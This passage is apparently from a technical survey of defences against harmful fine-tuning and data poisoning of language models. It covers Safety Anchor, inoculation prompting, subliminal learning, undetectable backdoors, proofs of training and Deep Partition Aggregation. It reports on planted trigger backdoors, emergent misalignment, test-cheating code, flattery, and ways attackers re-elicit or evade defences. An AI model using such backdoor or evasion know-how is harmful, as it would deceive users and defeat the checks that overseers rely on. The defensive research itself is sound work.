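The more harmful data they used in fine-tuning, the more heads had a positive difference. The shift was small, though. In one test the number of such heads rose from 553 to 580 as the harmful share went from zero to half. Surgery adds a penalty on positive differences to the ordinary fine-tuning loss $f(\theta)$:

$$f(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{|H|} \sum_{h \in H} \max(0,\, d_h)$$

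where $H$ is the set of all heads. Liu and colleagues also tried switching heads off, but their account of the result contradicts itself. The case for Surgery therefore rests mainly on how the models behave after training with it.

Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Anchor* that constraints inside a model are easy to get around, because many different weight settings produce the same output. To test this, they fine-tuned a model on harmful data while penalising any movement away from its original weights. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance from those weights hardly changed (0.90 to 0.88), but the harmful score rose from 8% to 73%.

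Safety Anchor constrains the final hidden state instead. This is the list of numbers from which the model directly computes the probability of each possible next token. Before fine-tuning, the provider runs the safe model on $K$ dangerous requests, called anchors, and stores the final hidden state $h_{\text{ref}}$ for each. Fine-tuning then minimises

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \|h_\theta(x_k) - h_{\text{ref}}(x_k)\|^2$$

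so the model has to process the anchor requests much as it did before. Lu and colleagues normally use eight anchors, but a single one cut the harmful score from 67.8% to about 6%. They explain this by showing that dangerous requests produce similar final hidden states, so fixing one also holds its neighbours in place. When they applied the penalty to earlier layers, the harmful score stayed above 50%.

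Safety Anchor also weakened a backdoor that made the model comply with dangerous requests only when a trigger word was present. The harmful score on requests with the trigger was 65.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.7% with Safety Anchor. The method can only preserve refusals that the original model already gives, so it does not help a model that was unsafe to begin with.

### How well the four defences work

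The table gives one typical result for each defence. The maths task is solving school word problems, and the review task is labelling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Arrows point from the result of ordinary fine-tuning to the result of fine-tuning with the defence.

| Defence | Model and task | Harmful share of data | Harmful score | Task accuracy | Extra fine-tuning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
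| Antibody | Llama-2-7B, maths | 20% | 23.9% → 1.2% | 10.9% → 15.1% | 77%, plus 4.8 hours once for alignment |
| Bayesian Data Scheduler | Llama-2-7B, reviews | 10% | 33.7% → 1.2% | 93.1% → 93.7% | 1.5% |
| Surgery | Llama-3-8B, maths | 10% | 27.6% → 8.9% | 64.7% → 68.5% | 26% |
| Safety Anchor | Llama-3.1-8B, reviews | 10% | 67.8% → 5.8% | 94.6% → 94.2% | 7% |

The defences add little memory during fine-tuning: 2.4 GB for Antibody, 5.1 GB for Surgery and 0.1 GB for Bayesian Data Scheduler. The time figure for Bayesian Data Scheduler is surprisingly low, given that each step also trains on a batch of refusals. Antibody's alignment stage takes a lot of compute, but the provider can run it once for all its customers, whereas the 77% overhead applies to every job.

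The experiments differ too much to rank the defences by these results. Hu and colleagues tested Booster, an earlier defence, on the review task with 10% harmful data and measured a harmful score of 8.3% with Llama-2-7B. Lu and colleagues tested it on the same task with the same share of harmful data, but measured 59.8% with Llama-3.1-8B.

Increasing the share of harmful data made little difference to the newer defences. Antibody's harmful score on the maths task stayed below 1.3% with up to 25% harmful data, and Surgery's stayed below 10% with up to 20%. Safety Anchor's score was at most 8.2% on Llama-3.1-8B with up to 30%, and Bayesian Data Scheduler's stayed below 2% even when every example was harmful. The type of task mattered more for Antibody, whose harmful score was 24.2% on a set of general instructions. This was lower than the 39.5% from ordinary fine-tuning but far from safe.

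Longer training is a harder test. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned for 50 epochs and found that some earlier defences failed by the fifth epoch, while Safety Anchor remained effective throughout. They compared it with the earlier methods Booster, Lisa, Vaccine and DeepAlign, but not with Antibody, Bayesian Data Scheduler or Surgery. Nguyen and colleagues ran Antibody for up to 100 epochs on the maths task, and its harmful score stayed below 10%. Liu and colleagues tested Surgery for only five epochs, so their results give little evidence about longer runs.

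Fine-tuning APIs usually let the customer choose the number of epochs and scale the learning rate, and either setting can weaken a defence. Surgery's harmful score rose to 23.3% at ten times its usual learning rate, although the model also became nearly useless at maths. Antibody's harmful score also began to rise sharply at ten times its usual rate. A provider that installs one of these defences may therefore have to narrow the range of settings it offers.

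A model with a low harmful score can also be too cautious. Hu and colleagues gave their fine-tuned model harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as one asking for the best way to poison someone in a video game, and it refused 21% of them outright. They attribute the refusals to the base model's limited understanding of language, but without the base model's refusal rate, it is hard to know how much fine-tuning contributed.

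Most of the harmful examples came from one public collection, BeaverTails, which also supplied much of the material for the defences and the tests, and this probably makes the defences look more effective than they are. Liu and colleagues did test Surgery on two other sets of dangerous requests, though, and its harmful scores were 9.5% and 13.0%. A determined attacker would also adapt to the defence. Li and colleagues found that defences built for one phase of fine-tuning rarely stop attacks from another.

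### Proving that the provider ran the defence

A customer who is promised Antibody cannot directly check whether the provider used it. The provider has a reason to skip it, since the defence adds to the cost of every job. Tests of the finished model may reveal bad behaviour, but passing them doesn't show that the provider used Antibody, because other training procedures could also produce a model that passes.

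A proof of training is evidence that a particular run produced a particular model. In the simplest kind, the provider records the order of the data, the settings and the random numbers, and saves the state of training at regular intervals. A verifier picks some of these intervals, repeats the training in each, and compares the results with the saved states. They rarely match exactly because different chips round numbers differently, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance, which leaves a dishonest provider a little room to cheat.

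A job of the size Nguyen and colleagues used, with 1,000 examples, 20 epochs and batches of 16, runs for about 1,250 steps. If the provider saves the state every 10 steps, there are 125 intervals to choose from. If the adapter takes up 100 MB, each saved state needs about 300 MB, because the Adam optimiser keeps two further numbers for each weight. The whole record then needs about 37.5 GB.

Repeating 10 intervals takes 8% of the original computation. If the provider never ran the defence, repeating any one interval will reveal this. If the provider skipped the defence in a tenth of the intervals, repeating 10 chosen at random gives about a 65% chance of including at least one skipped interval, and repeating 20 gives about an 88% chance.

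The verifier also needs the base model's weights. If the model is closed, the customer cannot be the verifier, and the provider would have to trust an outside auditor with the weights. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem by proving cryptographically that a stated computation gave a stated result, while revealing nothing else about the weights or the data. Such a proof can be quick to check, but producing one generally takes far more computation than the training itself. Attested hardware is another way to show which code ran.

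Even a perfect proof of training shows only that the provider followed a stated procedure on stated data, not that the procedure works or that the data is clean. The customer would also need evidence that the endpoint serves the model from that run.

### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

A dishonest provider could skip a defence or, worse, plant a backdoor in the model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved that a trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Their two main constructions protect the backdoor against different kinds of tester.

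The first works for any model and relies on digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, anyone can check the signature, and nobody else can feasibly forge one. The trainer adds a signature check to the model. If one part of an input encodes a valid signature of the rest, the model gives the answer the trainer wants. On every other input it behaves like the original model. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ, so sending more test prompts does not help.

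This guarantee applies to testers who can only query the model, like most customers of a fine-tuning API. Someone with access to the weights might find the signature check.

The second construction withstands testing by someone who has the complete model and the training data, but it applies to a much simpler kind of model. This model passes each input through randomly chosen functions, called random Fourier features, and training fits a simple classifier to the results. To plant the backdoor, the trainer draws the random numbers that define these functions from a distribution with a hidden pattern, and otherwise follows the normal training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar backdoor for simple neural networks with random weights.

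The results depend on the assumption that computers cannot solve certain problems in a reasonable time. For the signature construction, the problem is forging a signature. For the random-features construction, the assumption covers certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the random-network construction, the problem is detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few of the many variables in noisy data. The results do not show that a trainer could hide a backdoor in a fine-tuned language model from someone who can inspect its weights.

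The random-features backdoor would also get past a proof of training that accepts the provider's random numbers without checking them, because the provider carries out every later step honestly. The verifier therefore has to check how the provider chose those numbers too. For example, the provider could commit to a random seed before the customer adds random numbers of its own.

A customer who pays for adversarial training also cannot confirm by testing alone that the model is robust. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer can produce a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one, even though a slight change to any input can make it misclassify.

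## Defences built from the data and from repeated training runs

The ticket company cannot install Antibody or Safety Anchor itself, but it can decide what goes into the training file, what instructions to send with each request to the finished model, and how many times to train. Defences that rely only on these choices need no access to the training service's internals, so they work with almost any fine-tuning API.

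### Filtering and removing duplicates

One simple way to filter the tickets is to use an unmodified language model, which has not been trained on the attacker's data. The engineers use it to check whether each urgency label fits the ticket's text, and set aside any tickets it flags as mislabelled. This would catch a request to change a billing address that was labelled urgent, but not a ticket that contains the trigger phrase and really is urgent.

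Removing duplicates keeps an attacker from getting the same ticket into the training data 400 times, and removing near-duplicates also catches lightly reworded copies. This makes it harder to get past some outlier filters by placing poisoned examples close together. The attacker then has to write 400 different tickets, which is easy with a language model. Removing near-duplicates also discards some honest data, because an outage can lead hundreds of accounts to send almost the same urgent message.

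Filtering removes little useful training data when the bad examples are rare and separate from the good ones. The ticket company could discard 2,000 suspicious tickets and still have 38,000. Filtering removes far more when the same examples teach both good and bad behaviour, as Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) showed in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. In one of their six setups, the training answers gave useful conditional advice on medical decisions, but only 5% were free of dangerous recommendations. Models trained only on that 5% kept much less of the useful behaviour. Training for longer on the clean examples helped, but in some setups many of the answers were then too poor to score.

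### Subliminal learning

Filters that check content can also miss traits that the content does not show. Cloud and colleagues discovered an example in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
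2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. The researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining answers. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect with owls, using GPT-4.1 and about 30,000 lists of numbers. The original model named the owl about 10% of the time, and the fine-tuned model did so 25% of the time. One proposed explanation is that a model internally links some number tokens to unrelated words. An instruction to love owls would then make certain numbers slightly more likely, and training a student model to produce those numbers would make "owl" more likely.

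Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It depends on the adapter's size, which is set by its rank, and it disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instructions at the start of the prompt. A student that had learned to prefer wolves named them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%. Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

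A customer of Google's service can choose the adapter size, but no single size would block every trait. Using a different system prompt after training seems more useful, although it weakens the effect without reliably removing it. The ticket company faces this risk only if it adds examples written by another model, for instance because it has too few urgent tickets. In that case, it needs to know which model wrote them and what instructions that model was given, because it could not detect the trait by reading the examples.

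### Mixing in safety examples

Engineers can also add good examples to the training file, usually refusals of dangerous requests. Such refusals provided much of the protection in the experiments by Hu and colleagues.

*Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a backdoor defensively, to strengthen the effect of a small number of safety examples that show refusals. The defender puts a secret prompt in front of every safety example but not the other training examples, so the model learns to link the prompt with refusing dangerous requests. When the model is in use, the defender adds the prompt to every conversation to trigger the safe behaviour.

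The secret has to be hard to guess. If it were "You are a helpful assistant", an attacker could put the same words in front of harmful examples and break the link. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that the provider is the defender and that the customer may be the attacker. The ticket company could use the method itself, because its attackers file tickets and never see the system prompt.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, compared the secret prompt with a simpler method of their own. After fine-tuning, they briefly train the model on a single example of refusing to explain how to bypass security checks. OpenAI's API requires at least ten examples, so they used ten for GPT-4.1. The task in the table is writing database queries, and the task score measures how closely the output matches the correct query.

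| Training method | Llama-2-7B: dangerous requests answered | Llama-2-7B: task score | GPT-4.1: dangerous requests answered | GPT-4.1: task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.4% | 99.4 | 12.4% | 100.0 |
| Secret prompt | 6.9% | 91.5 | 3.9% | 98.4 |
| Refusal training afterwards | 0% | 99.4 | 0% | 99.8 |

The second method also worked against a backdoor that Zhang and colleagues planted in Llama 3 8B. When the trigger was present, the model answered 92.7% of dangerous requests before the extra training and none afterwards. Mistral 7B still answered 18.2% of dangerous requests with the trigger after the extra training, though it had answered 23.6% before any fine-tuning.

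Adding good examples to the training data can hide bad behaviour without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, for example by praising Nazis. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard test questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But with a system prompt requiring answers inside a Python template, 22.3% were misaligned when only 20% of the data was insecure code.

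The cue can be subtle. When fish recipes with poisonous ingredients made up 20% of the training data, 8.7% of GPT-4o's answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, compared with none of its answers to a user bored on a road trip.

Training on good data after the bad data worked better than mixing the two. A GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the Python template, but that was still about ten times its rate without the template. Customers who use either method should therefore test the model with prompts that resemble the suspect training data, as well as standard safety questions.

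Refusals would not protect the ticket classifier's urgency labels. The equivalent defence would be to add correctly labelled routine tickets that contain the trigger phrase, but the engineers can write those only if they know the phrase.

### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, engineers keep the bad examples but add an instruction to every training example that requests the unwanted behaviour. They remove this instruction when they use the model. Tan and colleagues published the idea at about the same time as Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper is titled *Inoculation Prompting*.

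Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learns to do both. When the training prompts also contained "You always speak in Spanish", it answered new questions in English, often still in capitals.

They suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour more probable under the model. An answer that already has a high probability has a low loss and usually a small gradient. If the instruction already leads the model to write in Spanish, training does little to change its choice of language. The capitals are still improbable, so the model still learns them.

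The same approach can weaken a backdoor whose trigger the engineers do not know. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger in the prompt and 6,000 of secure code without one. A model trained this way normally gives misaligned answers when the prompt contains the trigger. An instruction that the assistant is evil only when the prompt contains "an unusual token" greatly reduced the effect. Instructions that did not mention a trigger were much less effective. In the owl experiment, any instruction that mentioned owls stopped the preference from spreading, even an instruction to hate them, but an instruction to love birds did not.

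Wichers and colleagues tested the method on four other problems: flattery, rude replies, code that cheats on its tests, and misleading patterns in restaurant reviews. In the coding test, they trained a small Qwen model only on solutions that passed one visible test but did not work in general. With two of the four instructions they tried, the trained model wrote correct solutions more often than it had before training.

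They also found that engineers can choose the instruction by giving each candidate to the model before fine-tuning and picking the one that most often produces the unwanted behaviour. In four tests, the correlation between how often an instruction produced the behaviour and how well the inoculation worked ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The approach failed with a model that had not learned to follow instructions. It may also work poorly with models that refuse harmful requests, according to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026). In that paper, direct requests for harmful behaviour often had no effect, and asking the model to play a villainous adviser worked better.

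The ticket company could add a line to all 40,000 training prompts saying that tickets with a certain unusual phrase count as urgent, then leave the line out after training. Adding it to honest tickets would probably do little harm, since Wichers and colleagues saw no significant loss of task performance when they inoculated clean data. But the protection may not carry over to the company's data, because half of the examples in Tan and colleagues' backdoor test were poisoned, compared with 1% of the tickets.

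The method has several other weaknesses:

- Engineers have to know what behaviour to expect. An instruction about unusual phrases would not help against an attacker who uses the time of day as a trigger.
- Small changes in wording matter. In the flattery test, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".
- Two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested became more likely to misbehave when someone explicitly asked them to.
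- Early results suggest that the protection weakens with longer training.

The most serious weakness is that some prompts can bring the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of examples based on Hitler's biography, with a formatting instruction as a trigger. When the trigger was present, the model trained without inoculation called itself Hitler in 31% of its answers, while seven of the ten models trained with inoculation did so in at most 1%. But putting the inoculation prompt back raised the rate to nearly 100%, and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters produced high rates in some models.

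Customers of a fine-tuning API may find it hard to predict which prompts will do this. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the riskiest prompts put the model into an internal state like the one it was in during training, and that similar wording or meaning was a poorer guide to the risk. Customers can compare wording, but they cannot see the internal states. The ticket classifier is also exposed because its attackers write part of every prompt. An attacker who added a sentence about unusual phrases to a ticket might restore the backdoor without having seen the original instruction.

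Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduce this problem by leaving the inoculation prompt off a small set of examples that they are confident are clean. They repeat these examples with varied ordinary prompts and add the inoculation prompt to all the others. This teaches the model to behave well in many contexts and limits the bad behaviour to the inoculation prompt. In all six of their setups, models trained this way showed the unwanted behaviour less often under ordinary prompts than models trained with standard inoculation, and on average they kept more of the useful behaviour. Training on a full-size clean dataset left even less unwanted behaviour on average, so filtering is better when clean examples are plentiful.

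In the main test, the clean examples made up 5% of the data and were repeated to fill 25% of the training positions. For the ticket company, this would mean checking 2,000 tickets by hand and using each one five times. At a minute per ticket, the checking would take about 33 hours. The checkers should leave out any ticket they doubt, because bad examples in the clean set made the unwanted behaviour much more common, while clean examples in the inoculated set did little harm.

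### Deep Partition Aggregation

Unlike these changes to the data, *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) offers a guarantee about the finished model, but it requires training many models that vote on the result. Levine and Feizi proved that a limited number of poisoned examples cannot change the outcome of that vote.

The engineers first choose a number of parts, $k$, and a hash function $h$, a fixed rule that turns any example into a number. Each example $t$ in the training set $T$ goes into the part given by the remainder when $h(t)$ is divided by $k$:

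$$P_i = \{\, t \in T : h(t) \equiv i \pmod{k} \,\}$$

The hash must depend only on the example, so that adding, deleting or reordering other examples cannot move that example to a different part. The engineers train one model on each part. To classify an input $x$, they run all $k$ models on it and count the votes $n_c(x)$ for each class $c$. They choose the class with the most votes and break ties in favour of the lower class number.

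The guarantee follows in four steps:

1. An inserted or deleted example changes only one part, so it can change only one model and one vote.
2. After $r$ insertions or deletions, the winner has lost at most $r$ votes and any rival has gained at most $r$. The winner's lead has therefore shrunk by at most $2r$.
3. If the winner has the lower number, it keeps its place as long as its lead does not fall below zero. If the rival has the lower number, the lead has to stay at one or more.
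4. The prediction therefore survives any $r$ insertions and deletions up to

$$\rho(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c(x) - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'}(x) + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

Here $c$ is the winning class, and $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ adds one vote to any rival class $c'$ that would win a tie. The half brackets mean rounding down. Levine and Feizi call $\rho(x)$ the certificate for input $x$.

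Suppose the ticket company splits its data into 50 parts of about 800 tickets each. On a new ticket, 31 models vote "urgent", 12 vote "routine" and 7 vote for other levels. The certificate is $(31 - 12)/2 = 9.5$, rounded down to 9. If "routine" would win a tie, the certificate is still $(31 - 13)/2 = 9$. Nine hostile changes could narrow the vote to 22 to 21 at worst, so "urgent" would still win, but a tenth could make it 21 to 22.

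The engineers can calculate the certificate without a clean dataset. If their file contains up to nine poisoned tickets, the certificate shows that removing them would not change the prediction, although the prediction could still be wrong. Altering a ticket counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so a certificate of 9 covers only four altered tickets.

The same reasoning applies to backdoors, since $x$ can be a ticket that contains the trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not work without poisoned training data. This condition matters for fine-tuning because all 50 models start from the same base model. A backdoor in the base model would affect every vote, and the certificate would not account for it.

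### Keeping the certificate valid on a hosted service

The proof assumes that the same part always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi ensure this by sorting the examples and fixing the random numbers used in training. Google's service for Gemini offers customers three training settings, none of which fixes the random numbers, so repeating a job on an unchanged part might produce a model that votes differently. The attacker would not have caused that change, but the engineers could no longer attribute every difference between two training runs to the data.

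The parts must also stay separate before training. Earlier code rescaled every image using averages from the whole training set, which let one example affect every model. Levine and Feizi corrected this error. A data filter can cause the same problem. If the ticket company removes outliers from the full file, one inserted ticket could shift the average and change which tickets the filter removes from many parts. The company can avoid this by filtering each part separately or by using a filter that checks each ticket on its own. Exact duplicates are harmless because they all go into the same part.

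A certificate that covers 9 poisoned tickets offers little protection against an attacker who supplies 400. If those were spread evenly, every part would contain eight of them. The attack might still fail if planting a backdoor takes a roughly fixed number of examples, but the certificate would not guarantee that.

The engineers could instead hash the name of the account that sent each ticket, so that all tickets from one account go into the same part. The certificate would then hold against a given number of malicious accounts. The attacker's 20 accounts could affect at most 20 models, so a lead of 41 votes would guarantee the prediction, however ties are broken. With 50 models, this requires near-unanimity, such as 45 votes to 4. With 100 models, 65 to 24 would be enough, as long as each model can learn the task from about 400 tickets. The guarantee would fail if the attacker could easily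 open more accounts.

### What the extra models cost

Deep Partition Aggregation uses each ticket in only one training run. With the same number of epochs, one run on 40,000 tickets processes as much text as fifty runs on 800 tickets each. A provider that charges by the amount of training text would charge about the same for both.

Other costs grow with the number of parts. The company needs 50 training jobs, 50 hosted models and 50 calls for every prediction, so 1,000 tickets a day require 50,000 calls. It could stop calling once 26 models predict the same level, since no other level could then win, but it would know little about how many poisoned tickets it would take to change the result.

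Each job also has some fixed overhead. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi needed 1.49 minutes to train each of 50 models and 0.30 minutes to train each of 1,000. The total time on a single processor rose from about 75 minutes to five hours, although the models can train in parallel.

Splitting the data reduces the retraining needed for later corrections. If the company splits it by a hash of the account ID and discovers a hostile account, it has to retrain only the model that learned from that account.

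The main drawback is usually lower accuracy, because each model is trained on only a small part of the data. The table gives results for handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The median certificate is the number of inserted or deleted examples at which the vote is still guaranteed to be correct for half of the test images.

| Dataset | Training images | Models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
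|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The certificate can never exceed half the number of models, so a larger guarantee needs more models. But adding models helps only if each can still learn from its smaller share of the data. Going from 1,200 to 3,000 models raised the median certificate on digits. On the harder photographs, going from 50 to 250 models lowered it, and with 1,000 models the vote was wrong on more than half of the images. The best result for photographs covers only nine changes in 50,000 images, or 0.018% of the data.

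Fine-tuned models may do better because they have already learned a lot before they are trained on their part of the data. Levine and Feizi tested something similar in a version of the method that defends only against changed labels. All the models started with the same image features, learned from the full CIFAR-10 dataset without its labels. With 1,000 models, this raised the average accuracy of a single model from 23.2% to 75.8%, and the median certificate was 392 changed labels. The ticket company's base model likewise starts with general knowledge of language, so 800 tickets may be enough to teach it the urgency levels.

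### Later versions of the method

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a method that gives each model more data by dividing the training set into smaller pieces and using every piece in several models. A poisoned example can then affect more than one vote, but the planned overlap between models can still produce larger certificates than training on separate parts does. The service processes more training data in total because it uses each example several times.

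Another approach, bagging, trains each model on a random sample of the data. Its guarantee holds only with a certain probability. Levine and Feizi report that one bagging method gave smaller median certificates than their own method on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

A much better voting scheme may not be possible. If a model needs $n$ examples to learn a task, a dataset of $N$ examples can train about $N/n$ such models, and their vote can withstand changes to at most half of them. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that no defence can do better than this by more than a constant factor, provided the models learn from as few examples as possible. The conjecture is unproven, but if it is true, the ticket company would gain more from a base model that learns the urgency levels from 200 tickets instead of 800 than from a better way of splitting its data.

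### Why voting suits labels better than free text

Voting works for urgency levels because there are only a few possible answers, so different models can give exactly the same one. If the company used 50 models to write a reply to a customer, it would probably get 50 different texts with one vote each. The certificate would then be zero, even if all the replies had much the same meaning.

The 50 models could instead vote on each token, with the most popular choice added to the reply before they all continue from there. A 200-token reply would need 10,000 proposals, and the service would have to let the company interrupt every model after each token. The guarantee would be only as strong as the closest vote, because changing one token can change the rest of the reply.

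The company could also use another model to group similar replies, then choose a reply from the largest group. The certificate would hold only if that model always grouped the same replies in the same way and a changed reply could not alter how it grouped the others. It would be more practical to use voting only for decisions with a few fixed answers, such as how urgent a ticket is or which team should handle it, and let a single model write the reply.

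## How training code reaches users' devices

The keyboard's engineers, unlike the ticket company's, write their own training code, but it has to run on phones they do not own. In 2019 Bonawitz and colleagues described in detail how Google got training code onto phones. Google now trains keyboard models in a newer system that moves the training from phones to servers that can prove which code they run. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes this system.

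Suppose the keyboard's engineers had wanted to add per-example gradient clipping to the 2019 system, to keep a few planted sentences from dominating a phone's update.

### From Python code to an accepted plan

The engineers first write the training task in Python with TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software. They cannot look at real messages, so they test the task on proxy data, which has the same form as the users' data but comes from elsewhere. For a keyboard, this might be text from Wikipedia. Google's tools can also test the task on cloud machines that simulate phones and run the same code as real ones.

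Proxy data is a weak guide for setting the clipping threshold. Wikipedia sentences are longer and more formal than text messages, so their gradients may differ in length too. A threshold that shortens 5% of gradients in simulation might shorten 40% on phones and slow learning, or shorten almost none and give no protection. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar lesson from Apple and advises engineers to generate simulated and on-device data in the same way, because differences between the two can lead to wrong conclusions.

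In Google's system, the tools turn the engineers' Python program into a plan, so phones do not run Python. The plan is mostly a computation graph, which is a fixed network of basic operations, called operators, such as multiplying two matrices or adding up a list of numbers. The tools split the plan into one part for the phone and one for the server.

The server accepts a plan only if it meets four conditions:

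1. The engineers built it from auditable code that other people have reviewed.
2. It includes tests of the training task, and these pass in simulation.
3. The memory and other resources it uses during testing stay within a safe range for the phones that will run it.
4. The tests pass on every version of TensorFlow that the task claims to support. Google checks this with software that imitates an Android phone.

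Under these conditions, engineers could still start or stop several experiments a day, according to Bonawitz and colleagues. But the tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for. If the engineers test only the model's accuracy, a plan in which clipping has silently stopped working will pass. To catch that fault, they would need a test that supplies a sentence with a very large gradient and checks the size of the resulting update.

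### Old phones and missing operators

In a data centre, engineers can rebuild the training software whenever they need a newer version, but a phone may have a version of TensorFlow many months older than the one the plan requires. The old version may lack an operator that the plan uses, or it may have one with the same name that expects different inputs.

The engineers might, for example, use a new operator that clips a gradient to a maximum length in one step. An older phone would lack this operator but could do the same calculation with basic arithmetic. If the gradient is (3, 4) and the maximum length is 1, the phone first calculates the gradient's length, √(3² + 4²) = 5. It then divides both numbers by 5 to get the clipped gradient, (0.6, 0.8).

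Google's tools deal with many incompatibilities by rewriting the graph to work with the older software. They produce a separate version of the plan for each version of TensorFlow, and each version of the plan has to pass the same tests. Bonawitz and colleagues encountered about one incompatible change every three months that they could fix by rewriting the graph, and slightly fewer that needed complex workarounds, for a total of roughly seven a year.

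A new defence seems more likely to run into this problem than a new learning rate, because it may need operators that ordinary training does not use. If the workaround is too difficult, engineers can limit the plan to newer versions of TensorFlow, since the fourth condition covers only the versions that engineers say the task supports. The model would then learn nothing from people with older phones. Engineers could avoid this by running an unclipped plan on those phones, but an attacker could then use an old phone to get around the defence.

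Software versions were still a problem five years later. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, list them among the differences between devices that cause "countless operational challenges", along with computing power, network speed and availability.

### What the plan lets engineers set

Even with these restrictions, the keyboard's engineers can choose far more than a customer of Google's tuning service for Gemini, who gets three training settings. The table lists the main things the engineers can set in the plan or the task's configuration, with a possible defensive use for each.

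| Setting | Where it takes effect | Possible defensive use |
|---|---|---|
| Which stored examples to train on | Phone | Leave out text from a suspect source |
| The computation graph, including the model and loss | Phone | Clip gradients or cap the loss on each example |
| Batching and number of epochs | Phone | Make fewer passes over each phone's text |
| Learning rate | Phone | Make each update smaller |
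| Number of phones in a round | Server | Reduce the influence of each phone |
| Aggregation logic | Server | Shorten long updates before averaging them |

The closest engineers can come to filtering the data is choosing which examples to train on. Each app stores its own examples on the phone, and the plan specifies which of them to use. If the keyboard recorded whether the user had typed or pasted each sentence, the plan could exclude pasted text, and an attacker would need longer to fill a phone with poisoned examples. Engineers have to decide early which details the app should record, because a plan can select examples only by details the app has already stored.

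Defences on the server do not depend on the phones' software, so engineers could change how the server combines updates without worrying about operators missing from that software. Secure aggregation takes away much of this advantage because it leaves the server with only the sum of many updates.

### Which phones take part

Once the server has accepted the plan, phones can receive it when they check in. The keyboard app schedules a regular training job, and Android starts the job only when the phone is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as Wi-Fi. If any of these conditions no longer holds, the training software aborts the job and frees the memory. Google also limited the system to phones with recent versions of Android and at least 2 GB of memory.

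These rules protect the user's battery and data allowance but leave engineers little control over who takes part. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that in some countries most people rarely have access to an unmetered network. The model may therefore learn less from those users, whether or not a defence is in use.

Later figures from Google's on-device system show how uneven participation could be. In its 2026 comparison of the old and new systems, the team led by Daly and colleagues examined a Japanese keyboard model that trained for 38 days. During that time, 35.5 million phones met the conditions at least once:

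- 8.5 million contributed to the model;
- 20.5 million never received any work from the server;
- 6.5 million received work but never managed to finish it.

The server was more likely to select phones that were available often or when few others were. This could help an attacker, who can leave phones charging on Wi-Fi all day while ordinary users carry theirs around. Google limited how often a phone could contribute, which would have reduced the advantage.

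A defence that makes training on the phone take longer would probably also increase the number of phones that never finish.

### What attestation prevents

Google wanted phones to take part anonymously, so it could not verify users' identities. It relied instead on Android's remote attestation, which provides signed evidence that a device and the app running on it are genuine.

Attestation makes model replacement harder. The genuine app would not multiply its update by 300 to take over the shared model, so the attacker has to alter the app or write a program that imitates it. Attestation should block both, and it should also stop someone from using one computer to imitate thousands of phones.

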